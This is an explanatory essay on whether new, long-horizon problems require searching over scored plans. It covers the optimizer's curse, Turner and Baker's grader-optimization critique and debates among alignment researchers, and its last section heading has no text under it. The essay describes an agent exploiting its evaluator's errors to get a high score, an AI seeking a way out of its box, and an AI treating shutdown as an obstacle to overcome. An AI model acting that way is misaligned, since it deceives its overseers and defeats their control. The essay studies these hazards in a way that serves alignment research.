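# Does solving new, long-horizon problems require searching over evaluated plans?

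## What is plan search, and why might it be dangerous?

In plan search, an agent thinks up candidate plans, predicts how each would turn out, scores the predictions and acts on the plan with the best score. Chess programs pick moves roughly this way, and people do something similar when they weigh up job offers. The method is disputed in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Each score is an estimate with some error, so an agent that searches hard enough for the highest score may choose a plan that scores well mostly because of error. Some researchers conclude that nobody should build capable agents around such a search. Others doubt that really new problems can be solved any other way.

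The disagreement is hard to follow without a few fixed terms, and one ordinary problem is enough to introduce most of them.

### One problem, four ways to solve it

Maria has to move out of a third-floor flat by Saturday evening. She has a large wardrobe, forty boxes and no car. A *plan* is a sequence of actions, or a partly filled-in outline of one, meant to bring about an outcome. Maria's plan might be to hire a van for nine o'clock, carry the wardrobe down first, and make a second trip for the boxes. Her *world model* is the part of her that predicts the results of an action or plan, for instance that two friends will be tired by noon. Her *evaluator* is the part that scores or compares plans or predicted outcomes, here by weighing money against breakages and sore backs. Either part can fail on its own. Her world model may not predict that the wardrobe will jam on the second landing, or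 it may predict this but her evaluator may give it too little weight.

In principle, Maria could list every plan, score them all and choose the one with the highest score, an operation mathematicians call *argmax*. If a plan has twenty steps and each step allows ten choices, there are 10^20 plans, and scoring a billion a second would take her more than three thousand years. Nobody does this for large problems. Argmax matters as an idealization that a planner would approach if it had more and more time.

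A more practical Maria thinks of five plans, scores them and picks the best. Which five she thinks of depends on her *proposal distribution*, the probabilities with which an agent comes up with different candidate plans. She is likely to think of hiring a van, unlikely to think of lowering the wardrobe from the window on ropes, and hopefully will never think of burning the building down for the insurance. Her *search breadth* is the number of candidates she compares before choosing, here five.

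She might also start from a single plan and improve it. She moves the van from nine to eight, checks whether the predicted day goes better, keeps the change if it does, and tries another. She compares only two versions at a time, but after a few thousand changes, each kept because it raised the score, the plan may be very different from anything she would have thought of at the start.

Now suppose that Maria is a professional mover who has done five hundred moves. She glances at the staircase and takes the doors off the wardrobe. She is using a *policy*, a learned mapping from situations to actions. *Amortized planning* means using a policy learned from many solved problems to produce a solution without a new search. Maria worked out what to do years ago and reuses that work on every later job. Listing, sampling and stepwise improvement are all forms of *direct search*, which means generating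 candidates and comparing their scores each time a problem arises. Mixtures are common. For example, Maria may handle most staircases by habit but stop to compare two options at an unusual one.

The dispute concerns problems that are both novel and long-horizon. A problem is *novel* if nothing the agent has stored, from experience or training, solves it as it stands or after small changes. Novelty is therefore relative to the agent, so a staircase that is novel to Maria the beginner is familiar to Maria the mover, who has seen two hundred like it. A problem is *long-horizon* if the plan has many steps, later steps depend on earlier ones, and the agent finds out late whether the plan worked. Maria loses nothing if she discovers the narrow landing while carrying an empty box, but she loses a good deal if she has the wardrobe on her shoulder and the van is waiting. On a problem with both properties,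 the agent has no old answer to copy and few low-risk chances to learn by trial and error.

Results alone don't show which method produced them. If Maria's flat is empty by Saturday evening, her neighbors can't tell whether she compared fifty plans or followed a habit. An agent's plan can be about the best available without the agent having searched through the available plans to find it, though the two claims are easy to confuse. AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power, does choose by brute-force search, and theorists have often used it to represent very intelligent agents in general. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, objects that brute-force search and intelligence are different things that happen to look the same in the infinite limit. Whether new, long problems *require* direct search is a question about computation, so an agent's success on them doesn't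 answer it.

### The optimizer's curse

The statistical part of the worry comes from decision analysis, which firms and governments use to make choices under uncertainty. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) considered a decision maker who estimates the value of each option and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero, the chosen option is worth less, on average, than its estimate. This happens because the option with the highest estimate tends to be one whose value was overestimated, a tendency called the *optimizer's curse*.

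The proof takes three lines. Write v for an option's true value and e for its estimate. Let b be the option that is truly best, and let c be the option the decision maker chooses because its estimate is highest. Then:

e(c) − v(c) ≥ e(c) − v(b) ≥ e(b) − v(b)

The left-hand inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than b, and the right-hand one holds because no option has a higher estimate than c. The expected error of b is zero, because the true values alone determine which option is b. The expected overestimate of the chosen option therefore cannot be negative, and it is positive whenever the errors can push some other option's estimate above b's. Ben-Haim (2019) gives this argument in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, along with an intuitive version in which the best grade out of n exams will tend to lie in the upper tail.

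To see how large the effect is, suppose all the options are equally good and each estimate has an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a standard deviation of one. Each error has a probability of about 0.84 of staying below 1, so the probability that all n errors do is 0.84 to the power n. That is about 0.42 for five options and about three in a hundred million for a hundred. The winner's expected overestimate is the average of the largest of n such errors. There is no exact general formula for that average, but numerical methods give it to many decimal places, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares a dozen ways of computing it.

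| Equally good options compared | Winner's expected overestimate, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 6.45 |

The curse grows slowly as the search considers more options. With n options, it is at most the square root of 2 ln n, where ln is the natural logarithm. Going from a hundred options to a million nearly doubles it.

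The overestimate is largest when the options are equally good, since even perfect estimates could not tell them apart. When the options differ, the best one is often chosen because it is better, and the overestimate shrinks, though less than people first thought. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* the original paper, put the expected overestimate at 0.54, up from the 0.22 given by a faulty simulation. In that case, the decision maker picks the best option 73 percent of the time.

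Shared errors also weaken the curse. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four, so the chosen option's estimate is too high that often. If the errors always coincide, the chosen option's estimate is too high only half the time and is right on average. An error that affects only one plan can move that plan to the top of the ranking, but if Maria misjudges the price of a van, all her van plans look better or worse together and none gains an edge over another.

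Long plans can accumulate overestimates because they contain many choices. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who worked on the effect independently of Smith and Winkler, describes a tree of decisions in which someone picks the better-looking of two options at every branch. The estimated value of the whole tree comes out too high, even though each choice compares only two options. When the choices are successive and their values add up, the overestimates add up too. Choosing between two equally good options inflates the forecast by an expected 0.56 standard deviations of a single estimate, so twenty successive choices inflate the forecast for the whole plan by about 11 of those standard deviations.

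The same post argues that the curse makes forecasts over-optimistic but does not in itself make decisions bad. This is right, and people who cite the curse as an argument against plan search sometimes overlook it. Suppose that plans vary in true value with a standard deviation of one and that the evaluator's errors are just as large. The best-scored of a hundred plans will then have an expected score of 3.55 and an expected true value of half that, 1.77. The best-scored of a million will have an expected true value of 3.44, so the wider search finds a much better plan, even though the score overestimates that plan's value by more.

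The curse leads to bad decisions when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose Maria has one familiar plan, worth 1, which she scores exactly, and some strange plans, each worth 0, which she scores with a standard normal error. With three strange plans on the list, she picks one of them about 40 percent of the time. With ten she does so 82 percent of the time, and with a hundred practically always, so the extra candidates lead her to give up the good plan she started with. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to discount estimates according to their unreliability, which works to the extent that the decision maker knows how unreliable they are. Contractors face a closely related problem called the winner's curse, in which the firm that most underestimates its costs submits the lowest bid, wins the job and loses money on it.

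Still, 4.86 standard deviations is not catastrophic. The optimizer's curse supports an argument that AI is dangerous only if there are plans that the evaluator gets enormously wrong and the agent has some way of finding them.

### Turner and Baker's critique

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, and Garrett Baker argued in 2022 that two familiar AI designs supply both. One splits the agent into an actor, which proposes plans, and an evaluator, which Turner calls a *grader*. If the designers want diamonds, they build a grader that predicts how many diamonds a plan would produce, and they train the actor to propose plans that the grader rates as highly as possible. This seems to divide the alignment problem into two manageable jobs, getting a good enough grader and getting an actor that sincerely aims at high grades. The other design fixes a utility function, which assigns a number to every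 outcome, and picks the highest-scoring of all possible plans (the argmax).

Turner and Baker argue that an actor that succeeds in aiming for high grades defeats the purpose, because it pursues diamonds only where they raise the grade. If some plan would cause the grader to wildly overcount diamonds, the actor would prefer it to any plan that actually mines diamonds. They call this *grader-optimization*, where an agent's main or only aim is a high output from an evaluator. Its characteristic failure is *evaluator exploitation*, which means choosing a plan because of an error in the evaluator rather than because the plan is good.

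They illustrate this with a parable about a mother who wants her son to stop playing the fool at school and take his education seriously. She can shape what he cares about. One possible result is *evaluation-child*, who cares about doing what his mother would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. The other is *value-child*, who cares about working hard and behaving well. Evaluation-child uses a mental model of his mother to rate plans and picks the highest-rated one he can find. Value-child rejects a plan when he predicts that he won't work hard under it.

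For a while the two boys behave alike. Then evaluation-child gets cleverer. His mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and his model of her rates plans a little too highly if they involve time near the gym, so he drifts away from his homework and towards the gym. Later he starts to study the model as a procedure with bugs in it. Perhaps, Turner and Baker suggest, writing certain runes on an unused blackboard with his head cocked at 63 degrees makes the model return ten million, where a good day's work returns eight or nine. With superhuman intelligence he could compose an argument that drives the model's output to the largest number it can hold, or launch a second AI to do the persuading. By then nothing connects his conduct with school. Value-child can make mistakes too, and his values may lead somewhere bad for other reasons, but he has no motive to go looking for the runes. (How one would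 build a value-child is a further matter, on which Turner has his own proposal.)

Unlike the parable, the case against argmax doesn't depend on evaluation-child's peculiar motive. Turner and Baker start from an intuition in favor of argmax that is sound for everyday plans: someone comparing n plans should welcome a free look at one more, since he can always ignore it. But argmax considers every possible plan. If an agent can do one of several things at each step, and the plan runs long enough to make interesting things happen, the set of all plans includes whatever sequence of actions would mislead the evaluator most.

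Better evaluators do not obviously help. Suppose that a panel of enhanced humans thinks for 5,000 years about how many diamonds a plan would yield, then writes down the answer. At least one possible plan would damage the panel's minds and make them stop early and write a huge number. Suppose instead that a formula counts the diamond crystals in the predicted world a century from now. The search will then favor plans for which the prediction is wrong or the formula counts something that is not a diamond. Turner and Baker expect the same problem with goals as modest as petting dogs or playing tic-tac-toe, if a superintelligent actor searches a large space of real-world plans. They infer that the problem comes from the design and has little to do with how complicated the goal is.

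These errors behave differently from the ones in the table. With normally distributed errors, a million candidates produced an overestimate of less than five standard deviations, because very large errors are so rare. In Turner and Baker's cases, one absurd plan decides the outcome, however rare such plans are, if the search is exhaustive or if the agent understands the evaluator well enough to steer towards its faults. Evaluation-child works out the runes by reasoning, without having to try a billion blackboards. The common hope that judging plans is easier than inventing them may hold in general, but Turner and Baker argue that it fails when the inventor knows how the judge works and is trying to get past him. They are about 95 percent confident that nobody will train a grader secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90 percent confident even for a grader that is reasonably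 smarter. These figures are judgments, and the parable and the diamond cases are thought experiments that assume ruinous errors exist and that the agent can reach them.

There is an exception: an agent can safely take the argmax over plans if its grader gives a score of 1 to, for example, sitting on a particular chair and chewing gum in one exact way, and 0 to every other plan. Turner granted this in a follow-up and narrowed his claim. He now claimed only that nobody knows how to design an argmax agent that picks a real-world plan which its designers could not have specified themselves and which also does what they want. But people want a planner to find such plans when a problem is novel, so the critique has most force where planning would be most useful.

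Turner and Baker do not think every comparison of plans is dangerous. They give the example of a researcher who is choosing among three projects for next month and happens to be grumpy while considering the second. The curse may lead him to pass over the best project, but he does not expect the mistake to be fatal, because he considers only three plans and they contain only modest errors. In Turner and Baker's view, the curse varies in severity and is worst with argmax.

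### A computation that works against its owner

A second part of the critique would hold even if no plan ever fooled the grader. Turner and Baker take it from the *Non-adversarial principle*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. The principle holds that an advanced AI should be designed so that it never comes into conflict with its human operators. If the AI has an off-switch, the designers should ask how to make it want the switch to exist before they consider how to guard the switch. An AI that searches for a way out of its box is a design failure even if it finds none, because its makers are running a computation directed against themselves and relying on having thought of every exit. Arbital allows barriers as a fallback, like the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor, which engineers build even though they don't intend the core to melt.

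Turner and Baker apply this inside a single agent. In the actor and grader design, the actor spends effort trying to fool the grader, the grader spends effort trying not to be fooled, and the designers hope that the combined system will produce diamonds. In their view, argmax has the same structure, since the agent must make its utility function robust to the plans that its own search will find.

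The principle is hard to apply, as Arbital concedes, because searches that people want tend to contain searches they don't want. An agent looking for any way to fetch the coffee will, if it is clever enough, also look for ways to avoid being switched off first, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. The entry calls implementing the principle a major open problem. So when Turner and Baker appeal to the principle, they identify a fault in the actor and grader design, but they don't show that a general-purpose planner can avoid the same fault.

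### What the critique does not cover

Readers misunderstood the argument often enough that Turner wrote the follow-up largely to restate it. The critique applies to how a trained agent makes decisions, not to grading its behavior during training. A developer may reward a system each time it touches a diamond, and the rewards will change how the system thinks, but the resulting system need not be trying to obtain reward or to satisfy the rule that computed it. The worry is also not that the agent will tamper with a physical grading machine, since the grader may be a purely mathematical function or the opinion that Albert Einstein would have formed of the plan.

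In December 2022, Turner and Baker added a note that narrows the target again. An agent can use an evaluator without being a grader-optimizer, as a man does when he thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun. He would become a grader-optimizer if his only goal in life were to find and carry out the plan that he would evaluate as the most fun. So the critique has two separate targets, neither of which includes the man with five plans: an agent that pursues the score itself, and an agent that searches so widely that it encounters its evaluator's worst errors, whatever its goal.

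Other alignment researchers reply that he avoids evaluator exploitation only because his problem is easy. They argue that an agent facing a long problem nobody has solved cannot imitate a solution or learn one through practice. It has to generate candidate plans, predict their consequences and rank them with whatever evaluator it has, and harder problems will require a wider search. If they are right, evaluator exploitation is a hazard of capable planning in general, and designers cannot avoid it by not building an actor and a grader.

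## Must an agent that invents new plans generate candidates and rank them?

Researchers who answer yes have mostly done so in comment threads, or as one step in a longer argument about AI risk. Written out in full, their reply to Turner and Baker has five premises:

1. A novel problem has no stored answer, so the agent has to work out a new plan.
2. To find a good plan, it has to produce several candidates.
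3. Something in the agent has to choose among the candidates by comparing how good they look.
4. More capable agents compare more candidates, or better ones.
5. The harder an agent selects for high scores, the harder it also selects for its evaluator's errors.

If all five premises hold, an agent that can solve new, long problems will be prone to evaluator exploitation, whatever its designers intended. Some of the premises are nearly true by definition, but the argument also needs empirical ones to show that such an agent is dangerous.

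### Making one plan without comparing several

Premise 1 follows from the definition of a novel problem, but that definition can make the premise trivial. A mover who has learned from five hundred staircases may handle her first spiral staircase correctly at a glance. A defender of the argument can reply that the spiral staircase was therefore not novel. But if no problem that a policy solves counts as novel, "novel problems require search" is true by stipulation, and we can't use it to identify which problems require search.

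Premise 2 goes from one new plan to several, which doesn't follow from the definition. In the discussion of *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov (2022) points to Gauss-Jordan elimination, a standard method for solving simultaneous equations. It combines the equations until each unknown stands alone. Solving a large system this way may take millions of steps and produce an answer nobody has written down before, yet the method never scores or rejects candidates. Whether planning a house move or a research project can work like this is an empirical question, and most real problems have no known elimination method.

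Premise 3 can't be false if "search" is read broadly enough. A commenter on Turner and Baker's *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022) notes that any function can be written as a search by giving its actual output for each input a score of 1, giving everything else a score of 0, and taking the argmax. On this reading, a pocket calculator searches all the numbers for the best answer to 7 × 8. To support a warning, the premise has to mean more narrowly that the agent computes scores for rival plans and uses them to choose what it does.

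On the narrower reading, an agent can invent something without ranking anything. Another commenter in the same thread imagines using a language model to write a 600-token essay praising a company (a token is a word or part of a word). If the model draws one token after another from its own probabilities, it will usually produce a new, readable essay. If a program instead searches for the whole essay that the model scores highest, the commenter expects something like "good good good" for 600 tokens.

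A third commenter objected that sampling is maximization in disguise. Let p(x) be the probability that the agent proposes plan x, and let U(x) be the plan's score. Now look for a new distribution q that makes the expected score high without straying far from p:

maximize Σ q(x) U(x) − Σ q(x) ln( q(x) / p(x) )

The solution is q(x) proportional to p(x) · e^U(x), the original proposal distribution reweighted to favor high-scoring plans. The mathematics is right, but the maximization is over distributions rather than over individual plans. A network that has learned to sample plans from q can draw one and act on it without comparing it with any other.

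The tilted distribution also gives limited protection against bad plans. Suppose that one in a billion of the agent's proposals is a plan that fools its evaluator, and that this plan scores 10 points more than the ordinary ones. Argmax over all plans picks it every time. The tilted sampler picks it about once in 45,000 draws, since e^10 is about 22,000. If the plan scores 30 points more, however, the sampler picks it more than 99.9 percent of the time. Someone in the thread proposed replacing argmax with softmax, a rule that chooses each option with a probability proportional to e raised to its score. Wei Dai, a long-time writer on alignment, replied that softmax also almost always chooses an option whose score is vastly higher than the rest, so Evaluation-child's runes would defeat either rule.

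### Would an agent that searches less lose?

Premise 4 is an empirical claim about which agents do well. In the best-known argument for it, Dai says that an AI that takes the argmax, or does its best to approximate it, will beat one that doesn't in a fair fight, such as economic competition between AIs that start with equal abilities and resources. Dai concludes that it would be unfortunate if alignment meant giving up argmax.

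Turner replied that this is exactly backwards, because argmax wastes effort on search that works against the agent's own evaluator. He argued that an agent that thinks about what to think about next can exclude most of the space and use its resources better. Dai asked whether such an agent isn't still taking the argmax over whatever it hasn't excluded. Turner thought that description was misleading. He wrote that in most planning sessions he considers at most three plans, and that most of the effort goes into the learned habits and models that bring those plans to mind.

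The earlier example of choosing the best-scored of a million plans shows what Dai and Turner each get right. The chosen plan was worth 3.44 on average, and its score was too high by the same amount. Suppose a rival with an equally error-prone evaluator has learned to propose plans that are 3 points better on average, and scores only five of them. Its chosen plan is worth 3.82 on average, and the score is too high by 0.82. So better proposals can lead to a better plan than a far wider search does, with much less overestimation from the curse, which means that premise 5 doesn't apply to every gain in capability. But if scoring takes little effort, the rival would do better still by scoring a million of its own proposals. Its plan would then be worth 6.44, and the overestimate would again be 3.44. Dai's competitive pressure is therefore real wherever extra comparisons take little effort and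 errors are modest. Turner's reply depends on comparisons taking a lot of effort, or on some errors being so large that a wide search makes the chosen plan worse.

Dai also argued from human history. People limit what they think about, as Turner recommends, yet they still invent cults and crazy ideologies fairly often. An AI as competent as a whole society might need as much search as the society does collectively, and so might hit on dangerous thoughts as often. Turner replied that in most such cases someone else was optimizing the ideas to win over victims. Dai thought that many of the ideas came from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions, and Turner granted that dangerous thoughts may be more common than he had assumed. Neither counted such cases, so the history supports premise 5 only loosely, but it suggests that considering three plans at a time doesn't guarantee that an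 agent will avoid dangerous thoughts.

### Wanting is not searching

In 2023, people were remarking that language models didn't seem to want anything, and asking when those who had predicted goal-driven AI would change their minds. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that the models' lack of wants and their weakness at long tasks were more or less the same fact. He argued that plans keep running into unexpected obstacles, and that an agent that switches to a new target at each obstacle won't reach its original one. An agent that succeeds must therefore keep returning to some target whatever gets in the way. Soares calls this "wanting" in the behaviorist sense. If a blender spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start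 to talk as if it wanted to blend apples, though nobody thinks this of an ordinary blender.

He adds that the target need not be the one the developers trained for. Humans pursued meals, warmth and friends, which led to many descendants in the ancestral environment, but they later invented birth control. An AI that is good at removing obstacles in general may treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

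In an earlier comment, Soares gave a more specific reason why a long plan needs a reasoner behind it. A full research plan written in advance would need a branch for every combination of experimental results. Twenty experiments with two possible results each give about a million branches, and a surprising result may call for new concepts that nobody could prepare in advance. It is more practical to run each experiment and then think about the result. This is a good argument that an agent must keep computing as results come in, but a policy can do that too, by mapping each new situation to a next step.

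Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected that Soares had conflated two senses of "want". Suppose a system is good at answering the question "Which action would maximize the expected amount of X?" It will suggest ways around obstacles, and an agent that carries out its answers will look determined to get X. But if the system helps just as well when the user asks about Y instead, it had no attachment to X. Christiano argued that the case for AI risk depends on people being unable to control what an AI wants, and that the ability to get around obstacles on request doesn't show this. Language models already had this ability to some degree. He also asked for a task that Soares thought AI could not do without wanting things. He found one of Soares's examples, writing a long series of books with foreshadowing, weak because an author can decide what will happen and then put in the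 hints.

Christiano agreed that more powerful systems are more likely to want things, but he attributed this to training that rewards a system across many contexts and saw no special role for long tasks. He makes the stronger case about what behavior can show about a system's wants, but his reply doesn't show that search can be avoided. A system may well work out which action would produce the most X by comparing the predicted results of different actions. If so, it can recommend an action because it misestimated X, and the error will harm whoever follows the advice whether or not the system wanted anything.

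So the exchange concerns motives and leaves premise 3 open. This is consistent with Soares's wording, which makes no claim about an AI's internal states. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimizer by this definition, however reliably it keeps water in a bottle, because its designer did the searching.

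The same paper does suggest a link between search and novelty. Plants evolved heuristics, while humans evolved brains that pursue goals of their own and went on to build computers, which were completely novel in evolutionary terms. Hubinger and his co-authors offer this only as an evocative analogy. In a footnote, they say that they assume search is enough for a system to have coherent objectives, but that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

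### Would training produce a search?

Training might favor search even if search isn't required. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training tends to produce simple solutions, and that a search procedure is a compressed form of a complicated policy. For example, a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves can be much shorter than a book of openings and may arrive at the same moves.

Vendrov thinks this argument relies on the wrong kind of simplicity. A program's length is no guide to how long it takes to run. Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order, is about the shortest sorting program there is, but it needs 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items. Human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's parameters during training, works within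 a fixed budget of computation. Vendrov gives the example of a network limited to 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. If the network used half its operations to score a hundred plans, it would have 25 million operations for each plan, and only the other half would be left for generating good plans. A well-trained bundle of heuristics might make better use of the same computation.

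Vendrov grants that training may well produce a search in randomly generated mazes, which have few regularities for heuristics to exploit. The argument also doesn't rule out other kinds of goal-directed behavior. A thermostat, for example, compares the temperature with a target and acts on the difference without considering alternatives. One commenter asked what an algorithm as capable as a human would look like without any search. Vendrov admitted to having said little about this and offered AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II at a very high level and probably doesn't evaluate many possibilities before it acts. AlphaStar is good evidence that a policy can handle long games, but weaker evidence about novel problems, because it had practiced the same game on an enormous scale. Vendrov's budget also applies only to one pass through a network, whereas developers can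 run a network many times on one problem or program a search around it.

Part of this disagreement is about the meaning of "search". John Wentworth, whose case for general-purpose search Vendrov was disputing, uses the word for any general method that takes in a problem and returns a plan. Vendrov reserves it for methods that evaluate a number of candidates and return the best. In Wentworth's sense, a general solver of new problems searches almost by definition, but that doesn't make it subject to the optimizer's curse, which comes from comparing scores.

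*Searching for Search* (2022), a post written at the AI safety company Conjecture, makes the difficulty more precise by defining N bits of optimization as narrowing 2^N possibilities down to one. A process can do this without scoring solutions. A chess player may consider candidate threats rather than candidate moves, since every acceptable move must deal with the threats. Before looking at any itinerary, a traveler can work out that any long trip will probably involve booking a flight and getting to the airport.

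Picking one of Maria's 10^20 plans for moving house takes about 66 bits. Suppose she reasons from facts such as the width of the landing and the van's opening hours until eighteen of her twenty steps are fixed. That supplies 60 of the bits and leaves a hundred plans for her to score. If those hundred are equally good and her scoring errors are independent, she will overestimate the winner by 2.51 standard deviations, compared with about 9.3 if she had scored all 10^20. If she measured the landing wrongly, the plan will fail, but that isn't a case of the curse, because she didn't pick the measurement for making a plan look good. Her planning involves a good deal of search in Wentworth's sense and very little in Vendrov's, and only search in Vendrov's sense bears on premise 5.

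### Sokoban and the need for more steps

Computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, seems to offer a way to prove that search is necessary. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a warehouse keeper pushes boxes onto marked squares. He can't pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one early mistake can make the puzzle unsolvable. Deciding whether a Sokoban board can be solved is PSPACE-complete when boards can be any size. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input (as n² or n³ does), however long it takes. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, because a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of PSPACE. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. A neural network of fixed size and depth does a fixed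 amount of work before it answers, so it should fail on some boards once they are large enough.

The words "of any size" are essential, because an agent could play a small enough puzzle perfectly by looking moves up. An open board of ten by ten squares with four boxes has about 376 million positions, so a table of the best move in each would fit into 400 megabytes. With twenty boxes there are about 4 × 10^22 positions, far too many to store in a table.

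Planning theorists have studied a similar idea to this table, called universal plans, which prescribe an action for every situation that might arise. Marcel Schoppers argued that structure in the world makes small, effective universal plans possible, and a debate followed. According to *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* (2000), both sides argued with great ingenuity but did not settle the matter formally. The paper credits Selman's *Near-Optimal Plans, Tractability, and Reactivity* (1994) with one of the few formal results. Selman showed that if universal plans of polynomial size could always generate the shortest plan, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard classes of problems, would collapse, and most theorists think it doesn't. This is about as close as theorists have come to proving that a compact policy can't replace fresh computation, but the result concerns shortest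 plans, and Maria only needs a good one.

Long horizons make planning even harder. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998) report that, when the agent can observe the whole situation, deciding whether an effective plan exists is PSPACE-complete if plans are limited to polynomially many actions. Without that limit, the problem is EXP-complete, which means it provably needs exponential time in the worst case.

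These results apply to every algorithm, so they count against direct search as much as against policies. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002) devised a method that makes a new plan in each situation by sampling from a simulator. Its running time doesn't depend on the number of situations, which may be infinite, but it grows exponentially with the horizon. The results are also about worst cases, and the problems an agent actually meets may be much easier. A searching program can work longer on a harder problem, which a single pass through a fixed network can't do.

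An agent can work longer on a problem without listing and scoring plans. Gauss-Jordan elimination takes more steps on larger systems of equations and never compares two solutions. An agent facing a large Sokoban board could spend its extra steps reasoning backwards from the marked squares, or ruling out pushes that would trap a box. Researchers have had to look inside trained Sokoban networks to learn what those networks do with their extra steps. Even a program that tries thousands of complete sequences of pushes can stop at the first one that works. The rules predict the result of every push exactly, and the final check that all the boxes are on marked squares is never wrong, so any sequence that passes the check solves the puzzle, however wide the search. Premise 5 applies only if the evaluator makes mistakes, as Maria's does when she plans her move.

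## Does breaking a problem into parts avoid ranking whole plans?

Since the 1950s, programmers have written planning programs that work on parts of a problem instead of listing complete plans. In some cases, an agent that never compares complete plans still picks the one that best fools its evaluator.

### Planning without listing plans

In *means-ends analysis*, the planner finds a difference between its situation and its goal and picks an action that would reduce it. If it can't take that action yet, making the action possible becomes its next goal. Suppose Maria's boxes are in the wrong building. She could move them with a van, but she doesn't have one, so she sets out to hire one. The hire firm requires a deposit, so she looks for her bank card. The General Problem Solver, an AI program from about 1957, worked this way.

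Two of its creators, Newell and Simon (1976), illustrate the method with the equation AX + B = CX + D. A program could guess values of X and test them. A better program subtracts CX from both sides, because the answer shouldn't have CX on the right, then subtracts B and divides by A − C. Each step leaves the solution unchanged, and the program never has to choose between branches. Newell and Simon concluded that the amount of search doesn't measure intelligence. A solver with enough knowledge goes straight to its goal, and it faces a large search only where it lacks that knowledge.

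Hierarchical planning starts with an outline and fills it in. In one form, hierarchical task network planning, a programmer supplies recipes for splitting large tasks into smaller ones, and the planner keeps splitting until only basic actions remain. "Deliver the box" might become "load the truck, drive, unload". Georgievski and Aiello explain in *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2014) that such planners are fast because the recipes already contain much of the solution, which also makes them controversial. The organizers of a planning competition in 2000 disqualified one of them, SHOP, because its badly written recipes led to plans that didn't solve the problems. Researchers then argued about whether supplying recipes was cheating at all. The complaint has some force here, since a problem is less novel if somebody has already worked out how to divide it.

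A planner without recipes can get guidance by solving an easier version of its problem. FF, the most successful automatic planner at a competition in 2000, uses a version in which actions never undo anything, as Hoffmann and Nebel (2011) describe in *The FF Planning System*. In this version, a van that has driven to the new house is also still outside the old one. Any plan that solves the real problem also solves the easier one, as *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) points out, and a program can solve the easier one quickly. FF counts the actions in the easy solution to estimate how far it is from the goal.

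### Wentworth's general-purpose search

John Wentworth thinks that people plan mostly by such methods and that trained networks will too. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), he objects to picturing all search as "babble and prune", where an agent generates candidate plans and discards the bad ones. Suppose someone planning a grocery trip has a dozen shops nearby but a nearly full calendar. She looks for a free hour first, then picks a shop near wherever she will be, without inventing and scoring dozens of whole trips. When she remembers that frozen food has to go straight home, she moves the trip to the end of the day.

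The general procedure is to start with the constraints that rule out the most options and sketch a solution, ignoring the other constraints at first. Whatever the sketch leaves open becomes a smaller problem for the same procedure. For example, a program looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can look for one from Los Angeles to Sacramento as a smaller problem. The procedure therefore has to accept many different goals, which Wentworth calls being *retargetable*. Its rules of thumb often carry over from one goal to another because they depend on the environment. Checking the calendar first, for instance, helps a busy person plan either a workout or a vacation.

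Like Hubinger and colleagues, he expects training to favor compact solutions, and a single procedure that handles every subproblem needs fewer parameters than a separate procedure for each. A solution that needs few parameters leaves the rest free to vary, so more parameter settings implement it and training is more likely to find one of them. In the comments, Thane Ruthenis added that the environment also favors a general procedure, because agents keep meeting situations for which they could not have memorized a response, and some of their failures are fatal.

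Ivan Vendrov, who had argued that training doesn't favor search, wrote that the post had moved him substantially towards expecting search. He still rejected the argument from compactness, because he thought training favors networks with small weights, which need not have short descriptions. He added that if so many parameters were free to vary, engineers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice they could shrink such models only about twofold before performance dropped sharply. Lucius Bushnaq replied that small weights and short descriptions may be nearly equivalent. Vendrov also thought that the argument from recursion applied only to networks with loops, which the transformers behind language models don't have. That objection has weakened since 2022, because a model that writes out its reasoning and reads it back does have a loop.

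Leon Lang asked whether babbling has really gone away. A shopper who asks her phone for open stores doesn't babble, but the phone still has to search its database. Wentworth answered that babbling is fine on a small subproblem but hopeless on a large one. If one choice in ten works at each of Maria's twenty steps, guessing whole plans will take her 10^20 tries on average, while testing each step by itself will take about 200. Most of the work is finding steps she can test separately.

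Like Vendrov, Oliver Sourbut uses "search" only for procedures that weigh proposals. He pointed out that a practiced planner may need to weigh only one. General-purpose search can therefore involve very little ranking, though it can also involve a huge amount that nobody notices.

### A grid with 35 billion paths

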